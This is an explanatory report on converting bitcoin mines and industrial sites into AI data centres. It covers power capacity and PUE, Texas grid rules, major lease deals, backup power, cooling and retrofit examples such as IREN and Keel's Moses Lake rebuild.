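# Converting Cryptocurrency Mines and Industrial Sites into AI Data Centres

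## What is converted, and why AI developers want it

Converting a cryptocurrency mine or an industrial site into an AI data centre means using its existing power connection, and sometimes its buildings, for AI computing. The practice developed mainly in the United States, where Bitcoin miners had spent years acquiring large grid connections. From about 2023, they found that AI companies would pay more for the same electricity. Owners of factories, aluminium smelters and power plants have connections of similar size, and some have followed the miners' example.

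### What a mine has and what an AI data centre needs

The machines in a bitcoin mine repeat one calculation, called hashing, to find a number that meets a condition in the bitcoin software. The first miner to find one receives newly issued bitcoin. The hashrate of a mine, or of the whole bitcoin network, is the number of these calculations it performs each second. The machines use ASICs, chips built only for this task, which cannot run AI models. Thousands of these machines sit on shelves in sheds or shipping containers while fans blow air past them. The mine also needs an internet connection, a contract for cheap power and a substation, which reduces high-voltage grid power to a voltage the site can use. If the power fails for an hour, the owner loses only about an hour's earnings, so many miners have agreed to act as an interruptible load, a user that cuts its consumption when the grid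 is short of power.

An AI data centre houses AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, which train and run AI models. The chips sit close together in racks, give off a lot of heat and constantly exchange data. According to *Bitcoin Miners Have Signed $114bn of AI Leases* (Bizouati-Kennedy, 2026), customers of these data centres expect continuous high-density power of steady quality, advanced cooling, redundant fibre and guaranteed uptime. The guarantee is typically 99.99% or better, which allows less than an hour of outage a year, and operators pay financial penalties if they miss it.

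Little carries over besides the land, the substation and the right to draw power. CARNM, a New Mexico association of commercial property agents, reposted an article in early 2026 that also lists industrial cooling and networking potential among the things miners already have. This seems generous, since AI data centres often need denser cooling and several levels of redundancy, according to the same article.

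### Counting megawatts

Announcements give the size of a site in megawatts (MW), but they use the unit for two different quantities. Utility capacity is what the site may draw from the grid under its agreement with the utility. IT capacity is what remains for computing equipment after cooling and other overheads. The link between them is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses:

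IT capacity = utility capacity ÷ PUE

The investment firm VanEck's *Mid-September 2025 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2025) assumed an average PUE of 1.25. At that ratio, a 100 MW connection leaves 80 MW for computers. In practice it may leave a little less, because the connection has to cover the hottest hour of the year, when cooling takes the most power. Companies' figures can be hard to compare because some give utility capacity and others give IT capacity. The miner Hut 8 has leased out about 1,530 MW of utility capacity, according to IBTimes Australia's *Hut 8 Shares Jump*, which is some 1,220 MW of IT capacity at VanEck's ratio. The 401 MW usually given for the Kentucky lease of another miner, TeraWulf, is already IT capacity.

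An interconnection agreement is the contract that lets a large user connect to the grid and sets how much power it may draw and on what terms. The host is the company that owns and runs the powered site. The tenant leases the site and usually brings the AI chips. Some miners do both jobs. IREN, for example, owns AI chips and sells computing on them to Microsoft.

### Why the connection is worth so much

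A developer who starts on an empty field has to obtain an interconnection agreement and then wait for substations and perhaps transmission lines. According to VanEck's *Bitcoin Miners' AI Arbitrage Play to Boost Revenue*, a mining site with the right power, bandwidth and cooling can power AI chips in less than a year, while a new site takes four years or more. VanEck invests in bitcoin and may hold shares in the miners, so its estimate needs checking.

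A second argument for converting connected sites is that their owners skip the American interconnection queue. Adrian's *KI-Infrastruktur*, citing a study by the asset manager CoinShares, reports that about 2,600 gigawatts (GW) are waiting and that projects finished in 2025 had a median wait of more than five years. That wait shows that grid work in the United States is slow, but it is a poor estimate of how long a new data centre would wait, because the queue consists mainly of power plants and batteries that would supply the grid rather than draw from it.

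Permits may matter as much as grid connections. CoinShares counted at least 225 local moratoria or restrictions on data centres in 30 states, of which 151 were still in force in the summer of 2026. That July, New York's governor imposed a one-year pause on new permits for data centres above 50 MW.

Prices reflect the same scarcity, though imperfectly. CoinShares compared a sale in Northern Virginia, at about $27 million per megawatt, with listed miners whose connected but unleased capacity traded below $3 million per megawatt. The Virginia buildings had finished halls and signed leases, which must account for much of the difference.

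### Three uses of the word "conversion"

Only retrofits and rebuilds on site count as conversions. In a retrofit, the owner keeps the existing buildings and refits them. In a rebuild on site, the owner keeps the land and the power connection but builds new data halls. News reports also describe it as conversion when a mining company builds an AI campus on land never used for mining or manufacturing. That company has changed its business without converting a site, and it has to obtain power like any other developer.

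Company statements seldom distinguish retrofits from rebuilds on the same site. Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, said in a filing quoted by Protos that it would "repurpose" its remaining mining facilities for AI hosting, which could mean either. Applied Digital, which used to host other companies' mining machines, now describes itself as a builder of purpose-built data centres. One of its campuses counts as a conversion if its power connection previously served mining.

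The confusion also affects the cost figures. Bizouati-Kennedy cites VanEck's estimate that converting a mine costs $3 million to $4 million per megawatt, against $10 million to $12 million for building from scratch. CoinShares, as Adrian reports, puts the cost of conversion at $8 million to $15 million. The most likely explanation is that VanEck priced work that reuses much of the old site, while CoinShares priced new halls on an old connection, but neither Bizouati-Kennedy nor Adrian gives a breakdown that would confirm this. If so, the more expensive kind of work is common, since three of the four large leases that Bizouati-Kennedy describes from the summer of 2026 involve substantial new construction.

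### How the shift began

Bloomberg's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (2026) dates the start of the shift to around 2023. Bitcoin miners followed the example of CoreWeave, a cloud company that began by mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum (Weiss, 2025, *Google backs $3 billion deal with Bitcoin miner*). Ethereum miners used GPUs, which also run AI models, but Bitcoin miners' hardware was unsuitable for AI, so they could offer only their sites.

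Bitcoin miners' income fell in April 2024, when the reward for each new block of transactions dropped from 6.25 to 3.125 bitcoin. The bitcoin software halves this reward roughly every four years. A miner with the same machines, power bill and share of the network now earned about half as many new coins. On 3 June 2024 Core Scientific, then the fourth-largest miner by hashrate, announced 12-year contracts to host CoreWeave's AI chips. The agreements between the two companies have since grown to $10.2 billion, according to CoinShares' *The convergence of Bitcoin mining and AI*.

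In the second quarter of 2026, listed miners spent on average about $75,500 in cash to produce one bitcoin, and a bitcoin was worth $58,400 when the quarter ended, according to CoinShares figures reported in The Block's *Bitcoin price recovery unlikely to lure AI-focused miners back, CoinShares says* (2026). CoinShares also estimated that these companies make a yearly profit of about $1.5 million per megawatt from AI, against $500,000 from mining. By mid-September the price had recovered to around $77,000 and most miners were again covering their cash costs, but CoinShares did not expect those who had committed to AI to return to mining. Several had signed leases of 15 years or more, and Core Scientific had paid nearly $42 million to get out of an order for new mining machines.

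The threefold profit is measured per megawatt, and the case for conversion looks weaker per dollar spent. CoinShares estimates that infrastructure for a bitcoin mine costs $700,000 to $1 million per megawatt, about a tenth or less of its estimate for AI. The miner probably gets more a steadier return than a higher one for the extra capital, because the rent is fixed for many years and a bank will lend against it.

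### Google's guarantees

A bank will lend on good terms only if it trusts the tenant to keep paying, and some of the first tenants were young companies. Google backed one of them, Fluidstack, a British start-up that supplies AI computing. In August 2025 Fluidstack leased a data centre in western New York from TeraWulf for $3.7 billion. Google agreed to cover $1.8 billion of the lease obligations and received 8% of TeraWulf's equity. In September Google guaranteed $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's ten-year, $3 billion lease with Cipher Mining in Colorado City, Texas. Weiss writes that Google received 5.4% of Cipher in return, but Bloomberg's *Google Backs Crypto Miner Deal In Rush for AI Data Centers* (2025) more precisely describes this as a right to buy that stake.

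In both cases the guarantee covered a little under half of the rent for the first term. If Fluidstack stopped paying, the host could claim the guaranteed sum from Google, so the host's lenders could consider Google's credit as well as the start-up's. The effect on borrowing can be large. VanEck estimates that a long lease to a tenant with an investment-grade rating, under which the tenant also pays tax, insurance and maintenance, lets the host raise capital at a cost of about 6% to 10%.

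Google gave similar backing to Fluidstack's lease at Hut 8's River Bend campus in Louisiana in December 2025, and has since backed another tenant. According to The Block's *Bernstein sees upside for bitcoin miners Riot and TeraWulf* (2026), Google signed three agreements on 4 November 2026 to back lease obligations at TeraWulf's site in Hawesville, Kentucky, one for each of the first three buildings. The tenant is the AI developer Anthropic, which has a 20-year, $19 billion lease.

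### The size of the shift in late 2026

CoinShares counted about $65 billion of contracts that miners had announced with AI and data-centre companies by October 2025. Bizouati-Kennedy's total in August 2026, compiled from filings and announcements since June 2024, was more than $114 billion, including $44 billion from four leases in the preceding six weeks. That list of recent leases omits the miner Riot's $9.1 billion lease at Rockdale, Texas, signed in August. Riot then leased its Corsicana campus for about $28 billion, and on 1 December Hut 8 added a $7.2 billion lease, as The Block's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2 billion data center lease* (2026) reports. Adding these three leases brings the total to about $158 billion. This rough sum measures rent that tenants have promised over terms of five to 25 years, and it includes campuses on new land as well as conversions.

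Much less capacity is running than is under contract. CoinShares, in its report on the second quarter of 2026, found that hosts had more than 4 GW under contract but were billing for only about 550 MW, less than 14%. In June, VanEck's *A Framework for Valuing Bitcoin Miners as AI Infrastructure* (2026) gave a higher share, with about 25% of leased capacity delivered. The figures may differ because a host can deliver a hall some time before the rent begins, and the two firms may also have counted different companies. Leases signed over the summer will have lowered VanEck's share, since their first capacity is due between the end of 2026 and the second half of 2027.

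Morgan Stanley estimated in September 2025 that bitcoin miners had 6.3 GW of large sites in operation and another 2.5 GW under construction. Much of the 4 GW contracted for AI seems likely to use power that never ran a mining machine, so the contracts don't show that most large mines are becoming AI data centres. CoinShares expected at least 35 exahashes per second of hashrate (an exahash is a billion billion calculations), about 4.7% of the network, to leave the listed miners. At about 20 joules per trillion hashes, a plausible figure for a fairly modern fleet, those machines would draw around 700 MW. That is a minimum, because miners had switched off other machines earlier and will switch off more, but it is far below 4 GW.

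The companies' revenues are shifting from mining to AI at very different speeds. In the third quarter of 2026, TeraWulf received $63 million from AI leases and $13.2 million from mining. Riot's signed leases are worth more, at about $38 billion, but it still received $116 million from mining and $18.4 million from data centres.

### Time saved and observability

Conversions raise two questions. The first is how much time they save over building on new land, which VanEck claims is three years or more. The second is whether they make AI computing harder for outsiders to observe. Governments that wanted to limit or monitor the largest AI systems would need to know where the chips are, and a site that has drawn 100 MW for years attracts less notice than a new one. The chips would be hardest to locate in an undeclared data centre, one that its owner has not reported although an agreement or law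 requires it.

Observability is how well outsiders can learn whether an AI data centre exists, how large it is, who uses it and for what. They may learn some of these things and not others. At River Bend, the campus and the companies involved are public knowledge. Hut 8 is the host, Fluidstack is the tenant, Google is the guarantor, and the infrastructure supports Anthropic. But outsiders cannot tell from a lease or a building whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. At Corsicana, Riot is a listed company, and the campus and the lease's length and value are public, but the tenant is an unnamed AI lab.

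## Judging whether a site's power can serve AI

The megawatts a mine owner announces may include power it has only applied to the utility for, and power it must stop using when the grid is short. It makes sense to examine the power first, because an owner with money can add fibre or cooling but cannot easily buy a larger grid connection.

### Megawatts energised and megawatts applied for

Energised megawatts, those a site can draw today, are a small part of what developers have requested in Texas. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid for most of the state, treats any site with a peak demand of 75 MW or more as a large load. According to ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025), 5,302 MW of large loads had come on line by November 2025, about 2% of the megawatts in its process. That share is a poor guide to any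 one applicant's chances of getting power, because most of the requests had not yet reached a finished study. Requests had grown to more than 400 GW by the spring of 2026, according to Kang's *ERCOT Large Load Modeling Requirements and Model Quality Test* (2026).

After a study is approved, the owner still has to sign agreements with the utility, post financial security and obtain a separate approval to energise before the site can draw power. Demand then rises in steps as the utility finishes each network upgrade, under a schedule that ERCOT calls a Load Commissioning Plan. A site with studies approved for 300 MW might draw only 100 MW until a new line is ready.

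A site's potential capacity can far exceed the power it has now. MARA's *Shareholder Letter Q1 2026* (2026) puts the total potential capacity of the mining company's site beside the Long Ridge gas plant in Ohio at more than 1 GW. The bitcoin mine running there is 200 MW. MARA expects to reach 600 MW of AI and other critical computing "over time", with grid expansions and on-site generation. A tenant who needs power next year should count only the 200 MW and ask when the rest will be available.

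A site's size also affects which tenants it might attract. According to MarketBeat's *Marathon Digital Bets Its Bitcoin Mining Power Assets Can Fuel AI* (2026), MARA's chief executive, Fred Thiel, said that sites of 100 MW or more attract the largest cloud companies, while smaller ones suit smaller AI clouds and companies that answer users' queries. Many mines are smaller than 100 MW. MARA's 18 sites total about 1.1 GW, an average of 61 MW each, and its rival CleanSpark's 35 sites total about 1.8 GW, an average of 51 MW.

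### Why miners accept interruptible power

Firm supply is power that the utility commits to deliver around the clock, barring faults. A miner who accepts interruptible power gets a lower price or a payment in return.

CoinShares estimates that mining earns a yearly profit of $500,000 per megawatt, or about $57 per megawatt-hour. A miner therefore does better by shutting down whenever a utility pays it more than roughly that amount per megawatt-hour to do so. A miner that buys power at wholesale prices also does better by shutting down when the price rises more than about $57 per megawatt-hour above its usual level.

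Texas gives miners another reason to stop, because it bases its transmission charges on demand at four summer peaks. A large user that switches off at those peaks can lower its bill for the year. This saving may not last, because in January 2026 ERCOT was considering changes to the scheme to deal with the surge in demand from data centres, according to Blockspace's *ERCOT confronts AI boom with grid overhaul in 2026*.

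Senate Bill 6, the Texas large-load law of 2025, provides another source of income. The Senate committee's March 2025 version (King, 2025, *S.B. No. 6*) directs ERCOT to buy demand reductions from users of 75 MW or more before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. It excludes users that already cut consumption in response to wholesale prices, which would rule out many miners.

When a site switches off, it is often not contractually required to. Springer's ERCOT presentation, *Integrating Large Flexible Loads*, reports that the overwhelming majority of large loads stay outside the system through which ERCOT dispatches power every five minutes. Users that respond to prices can change their consumption at any time without telling ERCOT. A mine that shuts down every hot afternoon may therefore have a firm connection, and an AI tenant could run through the same afternoon at a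 higher cost. The assessor has to read the contract, because past consumption doesn't show whether the site was required to switch off.

### Thiel's case that AI cannot switch off

Thiel has argued that mines and AI data centres have only their power density in common. A mine can shut down at any time, he said in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Frederick Thiel on AI data centers*, but "If you're running an LLM you can't shut it off." He made the same point at a bitcoin conference in 2026, describing AI as base load, meaning constant demand, and mining as demand that a utility can shape (CEOInterviews, *Powering the Future Economy with HPC & Bitcoin Mining*, 2026). If he is right, an owner whose cheap power depends on accepting interruptions has to renegotiate the supply before it can offer the site to an AI tenant.

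The usual contracts support him. At the same conference, CleanSpark's executive chairman, Matt Schultz, cited a Duke University study of the American grid's spare capacity outside peak hours. He said users willing to switch off for 117 hours a year could draw on about 100 GW of it. The usual 99.99% uptime guarantee allows less than an hour of downtime a year. An AI host would also lose more money than a miner by switching off. CoinShares estimates the host's profit at about $171 per megawatt-hour, against the miner's $57. The tenant would lose even more than the host, since it has paid for the chips that would stand idle.

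Thiel has a commercial interest in this argument. He wants AI companies to pair their data centres with bitcoin mines that would switch off in their place, a service that is worth more if AI can't easily cut its own power use. He told the conference that Texas avoided a repeat of the 2021 blackouts during a severe winter storm because 2 GW of miners shut down. His explanation ignores everything else that changed on the Texas grid between the two storms.

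Thiel also qualified his own case. Power use in training drops between periods of steady work, and the power needed for inference, which means running finished models for users, rises and falls with the number of queries. He added that some operators of inference data centres no longer insist on 99.999% reliability, because several sites can cover for one another. In February 2026 his company, MARA, announced a partnership with Starwood to develop data centres for AI and other customers across its existing sites, so he evidently does not think the difficulties of switching are prohibitive.

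### The Phoenix trial

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a field trial that tested whether an AI cluster could cut its power on request. The researchers ran AI jobs on 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Software from Emerald AI, the company where most of them work, sorted the jobs by how much delay their users would accept. The strictest tier allowed no slowdown, while the others allowed a job's average speed to fall by up to 10%, 25% or 50% over three to six hours. To save power, the software could lower the chips' power limit, pause a job or give it fewer chips. Training jobs saved their progress before a pause so they could resume where they had stopped.

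Two local utilities, Arizona Public Service and Salt River Project, helped set the test. The cluster had to reduce its power over 15 minutes to 25% below its average level, hold it there for three hours, and then return gradually without drawing more than before to catch up. It did so on 1 May and 3 May 2025, during peak demand on each utility's network. When the team re-enacted a Californian grid emergency from August 2020, the cluster cut its power by 15% and then by a further 10%. All 212 jobs across the 33 experiments stayed within the slowdown allowed for their tier.

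The result is good evidence that AI computing can run on reduced power, but weaker evidence about a converted mine. At 400 watts each, the GPUs drew at most about 0.1 MW, less than a thousandth of what the computers on a 200 MW site would draw. The team measured power at the GPUs rather than at the building's meter, so the trial does not show how much the cooling load would have fallen as well. The team had also chosen the jobs and profiled them in advance, and no paying customer had to accept a slower service. Jobs that allowed no slowdown occupied between 0 and 14 of the 32 servers, depending on the experiment, and a data centre full of such jobs could cut its power much less.

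A narrower version of Thiel's argument still holds. A miner can cut nearly all its load for as long as the grid needs, while the Phoenix cluster cut its load by a quarter for three hours. That smaller cut would satisfy a utility with the same requirements as the two in Arizona, but not one entitled to disconnect the whole site. According to Blockspace, Texas utilities can now do this remotely to loads of 75 MW or more in an emergency.

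Even modest flexibility in power use could be valuable if utilities reward it. Colangelo and colleagues cite estimates that cuts of about 25% for up to 200 hours a year would make room for as much as 100 GW of new data centres in the United States. They call this far less than 1% of the time, but 200 hours is 2.3% of a year, and the cuts would reduce a year's energy use by about 0.6%.

### Whether a connected mine needs a new study

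An assessor next has to find out whether the owner may use the connection for AI. This depends partly on the grid operator and partly on the agreement with the utility, which might make a cheap tariff conditional on accepting interruptions or require consent before someone else takes over the connection. A lease avoids some of these restrictions if the host remains the utility's customer.

Under ERCOT's rules at the end of 2025, a large load needed a study if it was new, if it raised its peak demand by 75 MW or more, or if it moved its connection to a different circuit or added one there. A 200 MW mine that becomes a 200 MW AI data centre on the same connection meets none of these conditions. This is a large advantage for the owner, because a new applicant in Texas now joins a batch of requests that ERCOT studies together, and Utility Dive reports that the transmission plan for the first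 batch is due in the autumn of 2027. ERCOT revised these rules in July 2026 to introduce the batches, so an owner would need to check whether the same triggers still apply.

The exemption covers only what is already running. If a mine has an expansion under study, ERCOT counts a change in load type as a material change, which may lead to a full or partial new study.

ERCOT is now also trying to narrow the exemption for sites already in operation. It is concerned about ride-through, a site's ability to stay connected when the grid's voltage briefly dips. Computing sites in Texas have repeatedly dropped off the grid during fairly common disturbances. If enough of them drop off together, supply suddenly exceeds demand and the system may become unstable. An AI hall has different power supplies from a mine, often with batteries, and more cooling equipment, so it may react differently to the same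 dip even if it draws the same amount of power.

In March 2026 ERCOT proposed that material changes at existing computing sites should go through the interconnection process. ERCOT's *PGRR144 LL Model Submission and Review Requirements* (2026) gives the example of a change of technology that worsens ride-through. Hut 8, which has leased much of its capacity for AI, was among the first to raise concerns, and several companies objected to sending running sites back for study. In April ERCOT replied in its *PGRR Comments* (2026) that it would review only material changes that affect ride-through. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, then asked ERCOT to give up the power to reject such a change. ERCOT refused in further *PGRR Comments* (2026) that June.

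ERCOT's Technical Advisory Committee, on which companies and consumers vote, backed the proposal on 26 August, according to ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2026). The review of new equipment would apply even if the site's size stayed the same. The proposal still needed approval from the Public Utility Commission of Texas. If the commission approves it, a mine that is already connected will not have to join the queue for new power, but its owner will probably have to show ERCOT how the new equipment behaves before installing it.

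The same proposal also affects factory owners, because it requires every large load to supply detailed computer models of its electrical behaviour. Air Liquide, an industrial gas company, voted against the proposal because it considered the models an unnecessary expense for traditional plants, which do not behave like data centres.

Under the June 2026 draft that Kang presented, an AI hall would have to stay connected for at least half a second if the voltage fell to between 50% and 80% of normal, and restore at least 90% of its load within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Texas approved ride-through rules in July. Utility Dive, quoting the firm Kenteel Engineering, reports that a site that fails has 90 days to explain why, 90 more to draw up a plan and 180 to carry it out. ERCOT can also disconnect a site that poses an imminent risk to the grid. ERCOT had earlier proposed a limited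 exemption for sites with approval to energise by 14 November 2025, which would cover many mines. A host would want to know whether the exemption would still apply after every computer on the site is replaced.

Senate Bill 6 is less strict about old connections than new ones. In the committee's version, its standards apply to anyone asking for a "new or expanded" connection at a site that would exceed 75 MW, and it contains no clause on a change of use. Applicants under the enacted law must put up $100,000 for studies and disclose whether they control the site, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. The committee's version requires equipment that lets the utility cut a site off in an emergency, but only for loads connected after 31 December 2025. Under that wording, an older mine can offer an AI tenant some protection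 from disconnection that a new site can't. The mine may lose part of this advantage if it expands. If a 200 MW mine asked for another 20 MW, the addition would be below the 75 MW that triggers an ERCOT study, but it would seem to fall under the law's standards for expanded connections.

Sites beside power plants may also have to reduce their demand in emergencies. In August 2026, Texas approved an AI data centre next to a wind farm on that condition. Utility Dive reports that the commissioners did not want one user on the site to keep drawing power while another switched off, because the aim was to free the generation for the grid.

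### The substation and the rest of the site

The power a site can reliably supply depends on its transformers as well as its grid connection. Suppose a mine takes its 200 MW through two transformers of 100 MW each. If one fails, the miner loses half its hashing until someone repairs it, and may consider that a fair risk. An AI tenant who wants to keep running through such a failure can use only 100 MW, unless the owner installs a third transformer, which can take a long time to arrive. The assessor therefore needs to know each transformer's rating and present load, and how much space is left for another, as well as the total on the utility contract.

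Besides power, an AI tenant normally wants at least two fibre routes, laid so that a single accident could not cut them all. A mine sends little data and can manage with one modest internet line, so converting a remote site may require many miles of new cable.

Water supply matters mainly if the cooling system evaporates water. A closed system uses much less but generally needs more electricity on hot days, so a water shortage can reduce the megawatts left for computers. The land has to hold cooling equipment and backup generators, and a rebuild on site also needs room for new halls, perhaps while the old mine keeps running. Removing thousands of mining fans may make a site quieter, but large coolers and generators are also noisy and the mine's permit may not cover them, so noise limits are worth rechecking.

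### A site with 200 MW

A mine might have 200 MW of utility capacity, of which the utility guarantees only 120 MW at all times. Dividing that 120 MW by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) gives the IT capacity that the guaranteed power can support.

| Supply | IT capacity at a peak PUE of 1.4 | IT capacity at a peak PUE of 1.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 200 MW | 143 MW | 167 MW |
| The firm 120 MW | 86 MW | 100 MW |
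| The interruptible 80 MW | 57 MW | 67 MW |

The calculation has to use the PUE for the hottest hour. If this site averages 1.2 over the year but reaches 1.4 in a heatwave, a host who promised 167 MW would then need 233 MW, 33 MW more than the contract allows. A PUE of 1.4 is plausible. In one example Kang uses to model a computing site, 30% of the power goes to cooling and 70% to computers and their power supplies, which corresponds to a PUE of about 1.4.

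A host who promises the safe 143 MW of computing has power to spare for most of the year. At a PUE of 1.2, the computers and their cooling draw about 171 MW, which leaves 29 MW unused. Schultz proposes using this spare power to mine bitcoin and switching off the mining machines in hot weather. He estimates that the data centre at a 250 MW site would need the last 50 or 60 MW only 5% or 6% of the time.

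The limit on firm power reduces this host's usable IT capacity more than the weather does. A tenant that requires firm power can get 86 MW of IT capacity at the higher PUE, 40% less than the headline connection appears to offer. The owner can still earn some money by mining with the other 80 MW, because mining suits interruptible power.

If a more flexible tenant agreed to cut its demand by a quarter on request, as the Phoenix cluster did, the site could run at 160 MW and drop to 120 MW when the utility asked. That would support about 114 MW of IT capacity, 28 MW more than firm supply alone allows. The calculation assumes that cooling demand falls in proportion to computing demand and that the utility never needs a cut to last longer than the tenant has agreed to. The arrangement would not work if the utility could withdraw the 80 MW for a whole day and the tenant had agreed to cuts of only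 three hours.

Solar panels and batteries on the site would also help, though probably not enough to close the 40% gap here. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (Butt, Fatima and Li, 2026) modelled a data centre that spent $100 million on them and found that it could use a grid connection about 6% to 13% smaller. With a budget of $10 million, delaying 5% of the load by an hour cut the battery capacity needed from 15.3 to 4.9 megawatt-hours.

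## Rebuilding a bitcoin mine for AI hardware

When an AI tenant takes over a bitcoin mine, the grid connection and most of the substation usually stay. Most of the equipment between the substation and the chips has to change, because a rack of AI chips can draw more than ten times as much power as a rack of mining machines, and AI users tolerate far less downtime than miners do. The amount of work depends largely on which chips the tenant wants. Air-cooled AI chips can go into some mining buildings after a few weeks of refitting, but Nvidia's densest systems generally need new halls.

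### From the substation to the rack

A mine's substation already delivers the right amount of power, so its main weakness is a lack of spare equipment. *From Bitcoin to AI* (Bajarin, 2025) notes that mines often rely on one or two transmission lines and a few transformers. Adding a transformer is fairly simple if the site has space and the grid has capacity, although a large one can take two to three years to arrive. Adding a transmission line is much harder, and in many places it takes years to permit and build even when the owner offers to pay. A mine at the end of a single line may therefore have to rely on its own generators if that line fails.

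The larger changes are inside the site. Mining machines typically run at 208 to 240 volts, while AI halls distribute power at 480 volts or more. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same power, which matters when one rack uses as much electricity as a hundred homes. Bajarin expects the owner to replace the low-voltage transformers, the switchgear and the wiring to the racks. Medium-voltage transformers and switchgear often take one to two years to deliver, which can delay a conversion even at a site with plenty of power.

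A mining rack draws around 10 kW. A rack of GB300 chips, the Nvidia system that IREN is installing for Microsoft in Texas, draws about 135 kW. That figure comes from *IREN Ltd 2026財年Q1業績直播*, a machine-generated transcript of IREN's November 2025 earnings call that 業績會第一現場 posted on the broker Futu's website. At these densities, 100 MW of computers would fill about 10,000 mining racks or 740 GB300 racks.

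IREN designed its new Texas halls for up to 200 kW per rack so that they can take later generations of chips. That may not be enough for long, because Nvidia intends to start shipping systems of more than 500 kW per rack by the end of 2027, according to *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories* (Smolaks, 2025). A host with a 15-year lease may have to replace much of its power distribution and cooling before the lease ends.

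### Batteries and generators

Most mines cannot run without the grid. Smolaks, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, writes that they have no batteries, generators or fuel. An AI hall normally has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), batteries and electronics that take over the moment grid power fails and give the generators time to start. The UPS also smooths brief voltage dips that a mining machine can tolerate.

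AI customers expect a site to be available roughly 99.98% to 99.995% of the time, according to Bajarin. This allows about 26 to 105 minutes of downtime a year.

To meet these targets, developers often install generators with 1.2 to 2 times the IT capacity. A hall with 100 MW of computers would then have 120 to 200 MW of generators, enough to run the cooling too and to make up for some generators failing to start. Many tenants also want the site to be concurrently maintainable, meaning staff can service any piece of power or cooling equipment while the computers keep running. This requires the host to duplicate much of the equipment.

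Bajarin warns that a single power fluctuation can crash a training run of several days and corrupt the results. Training jobs can resume from their last save, as they did in the Phoenix trial, so usually only the work since that save is lost. But a crash across thousands of chips still wastes expensive computing time, and at a site with frequent voltage dips, training runs would crash often without a UPS.

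### Cooling

Air can cool both mining machines and AI chips, but Bajarin estimates that it works for AI chips only up to about 30 to 40 kW per rack. Above that, the hall needs direct-to-chip liquid cooling, and almost no mine has any of the equipment for it. Pumps push coolant through metal plates attached to the chips and on to a heat exchanger called a coolant distribution unit. There the coolant warms a separate water loop, which carries the heat to coolers outside the building.

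An owner can avoid liquid cooling by choosing air-cooled chips and spreading them across more racks. At 30 kW per rack, four or five racks use as much power as one GB300 rack. Mines often have the floor space for this because mining machines are spread out. But the greater distance between chips makes it harder to link them closely for training large models.

Liquid cooling needs its own backup, because dense racks overheat quickly if the pumps or chillers stop. For its first 100 MW hall at Ellendale, North Dakota, Applied Digital planned to store 360,000 gallons (1.36 million litres) of chilled water, according to Smolaks. If that water warmed by 10°C, it could absorb 100 MW of heat for about nine and a half minutes. That should give the generators time to start and get the chillers running again.

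### Buildings, networks and security

AI racks are much heavier than mining racks, and the ceiling may also have to carry power lines, cables and coolant pipes. Bajarin writes that many mining warehouses have light frames that would need reinforcing. Some mines have no building worth keeping, because their machines stand outdoors with little more than a rain cover.

The site needs better fibre to the outside and an internal network that a mine doesn't have. Mining machines work separately, so one can fail without affecting the rest. During training, thousands of AI chips constantly exchange results, so a broken link can hold up many of them. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, even a tiny failure rate among the optical connections causes dozens of faults a day, so the operator needs software that detects them and reroutes traffic.

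The internal network raises the cost of both the building and the computers. IREN designed its Texas halls so that 100 MW of chips could work as one cluster. Its chief commercial officer, Kent Draper, told analysts on the November call that this design requires considerable extra infrastructure, which some other customers will not need.

Physical security also has to improve, because AI hardware is worth much more than mining machines. IREN agreed to pay $5.8 billion for the 76,000 GPUs and related equipment for its Microsoft contract, or about $76,000 per GPU and $5.5 million per rack of 72. Smolaks says miners generally regard their machines as disposable. A host with AI tenants will probably have to control and record who enters each hall, while a fence and a few cameras might be enough for a remote mine.

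### Two retrofits

IREN has three mining sites in British Columbia. Baxtel's *IREN* lists them as Prince George (50 MW), Mackenzie (80 MW) and Canal Flats (30 MW), which is on the site of a closed lumber mill. IREN is replacing the mining machines there with AI chips in the existing buildings.

Draper said on the November call that most of the work is removing the ASICs and their racks, then installing standard data-centre racks and power distribution units, which feed electricity to the servers in each rack. He said this takes weeks and costs little. Redundancy, if a customer wants it, typically adds about $2 million per megawatt, or around $100 million for a site the size of Prince George.

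This is far less work than Bajarin describes, mostly because of the choice of chips. IREN chose air-cooled versions of Nvidia's B200 and B300, so it didn't need liquid cooling. By February 2026 it had finished refitting Prince George and was waiting for the remaining GPUs, according to the Equibles transcript of its next earnings call. IREN planned to use the same method at Mackenzie and Canal Flats, which were to receive another 40,000 GPUs.

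Draper, speaking to investors, gave no total cost for the work. There is a firmer figure for Riot's refit of an existing building at Rockdale, Texas, for AMD, which competes with Nvidia in designing AI chips. TheEnergyMag's *Riot Stock Jumps 12% as AMD Deal Anchors Texas AI Data Center* reported in January 2026 that the first phase provides 25 MW of IT capacity for $89.8 million, or $3.6 million per megawatt. Blockspace's *Riot inks AI hosting deal with AMD* adds that the refit had to meet AMD's high-density specifications. A retrofit can therefore involve more than swapping racks, though it then costs more than IREN's simplest version.

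### A rebuild at Moses Lake

Keel Infrastructure, a mining company formerly called Bitfarms, chose to demolish the mining building on its six-acre, 18 MW site at Moses Lake, Washington. Mining stopped on 28 April 2026, and by August Keel had cleared the building and received the first modules for its replacement, according to Data Center Frontier's *Moses Lake Moves From Bitcoin to AI and HPC*. Keel kept the land and its connection to the local utility, Grant County Public Utility District.

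The main contract, worth $128.7 million, is with Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres. According to Keel's 2025 annual filing, the contract covers engineering, procurement, manufacturing, factory testing and on-site support. Baxtel's *Keel* reports that the work includes liquid cooling.

A separate supplier, PowerSecure, will provide backup power. Its system combines generators with electrical equipment and controls, according to Asianet Newsable's *KEEL Stock On Track To Break 4-Day Rally* (2026). Keel can also run the generators at busy times to draw less from the grid. The companies did not disclose the price or generating capacity, according to TheEnergyMag's *Keel Taps PowerSecure for Backup Power at Moses Lake Data Center*.

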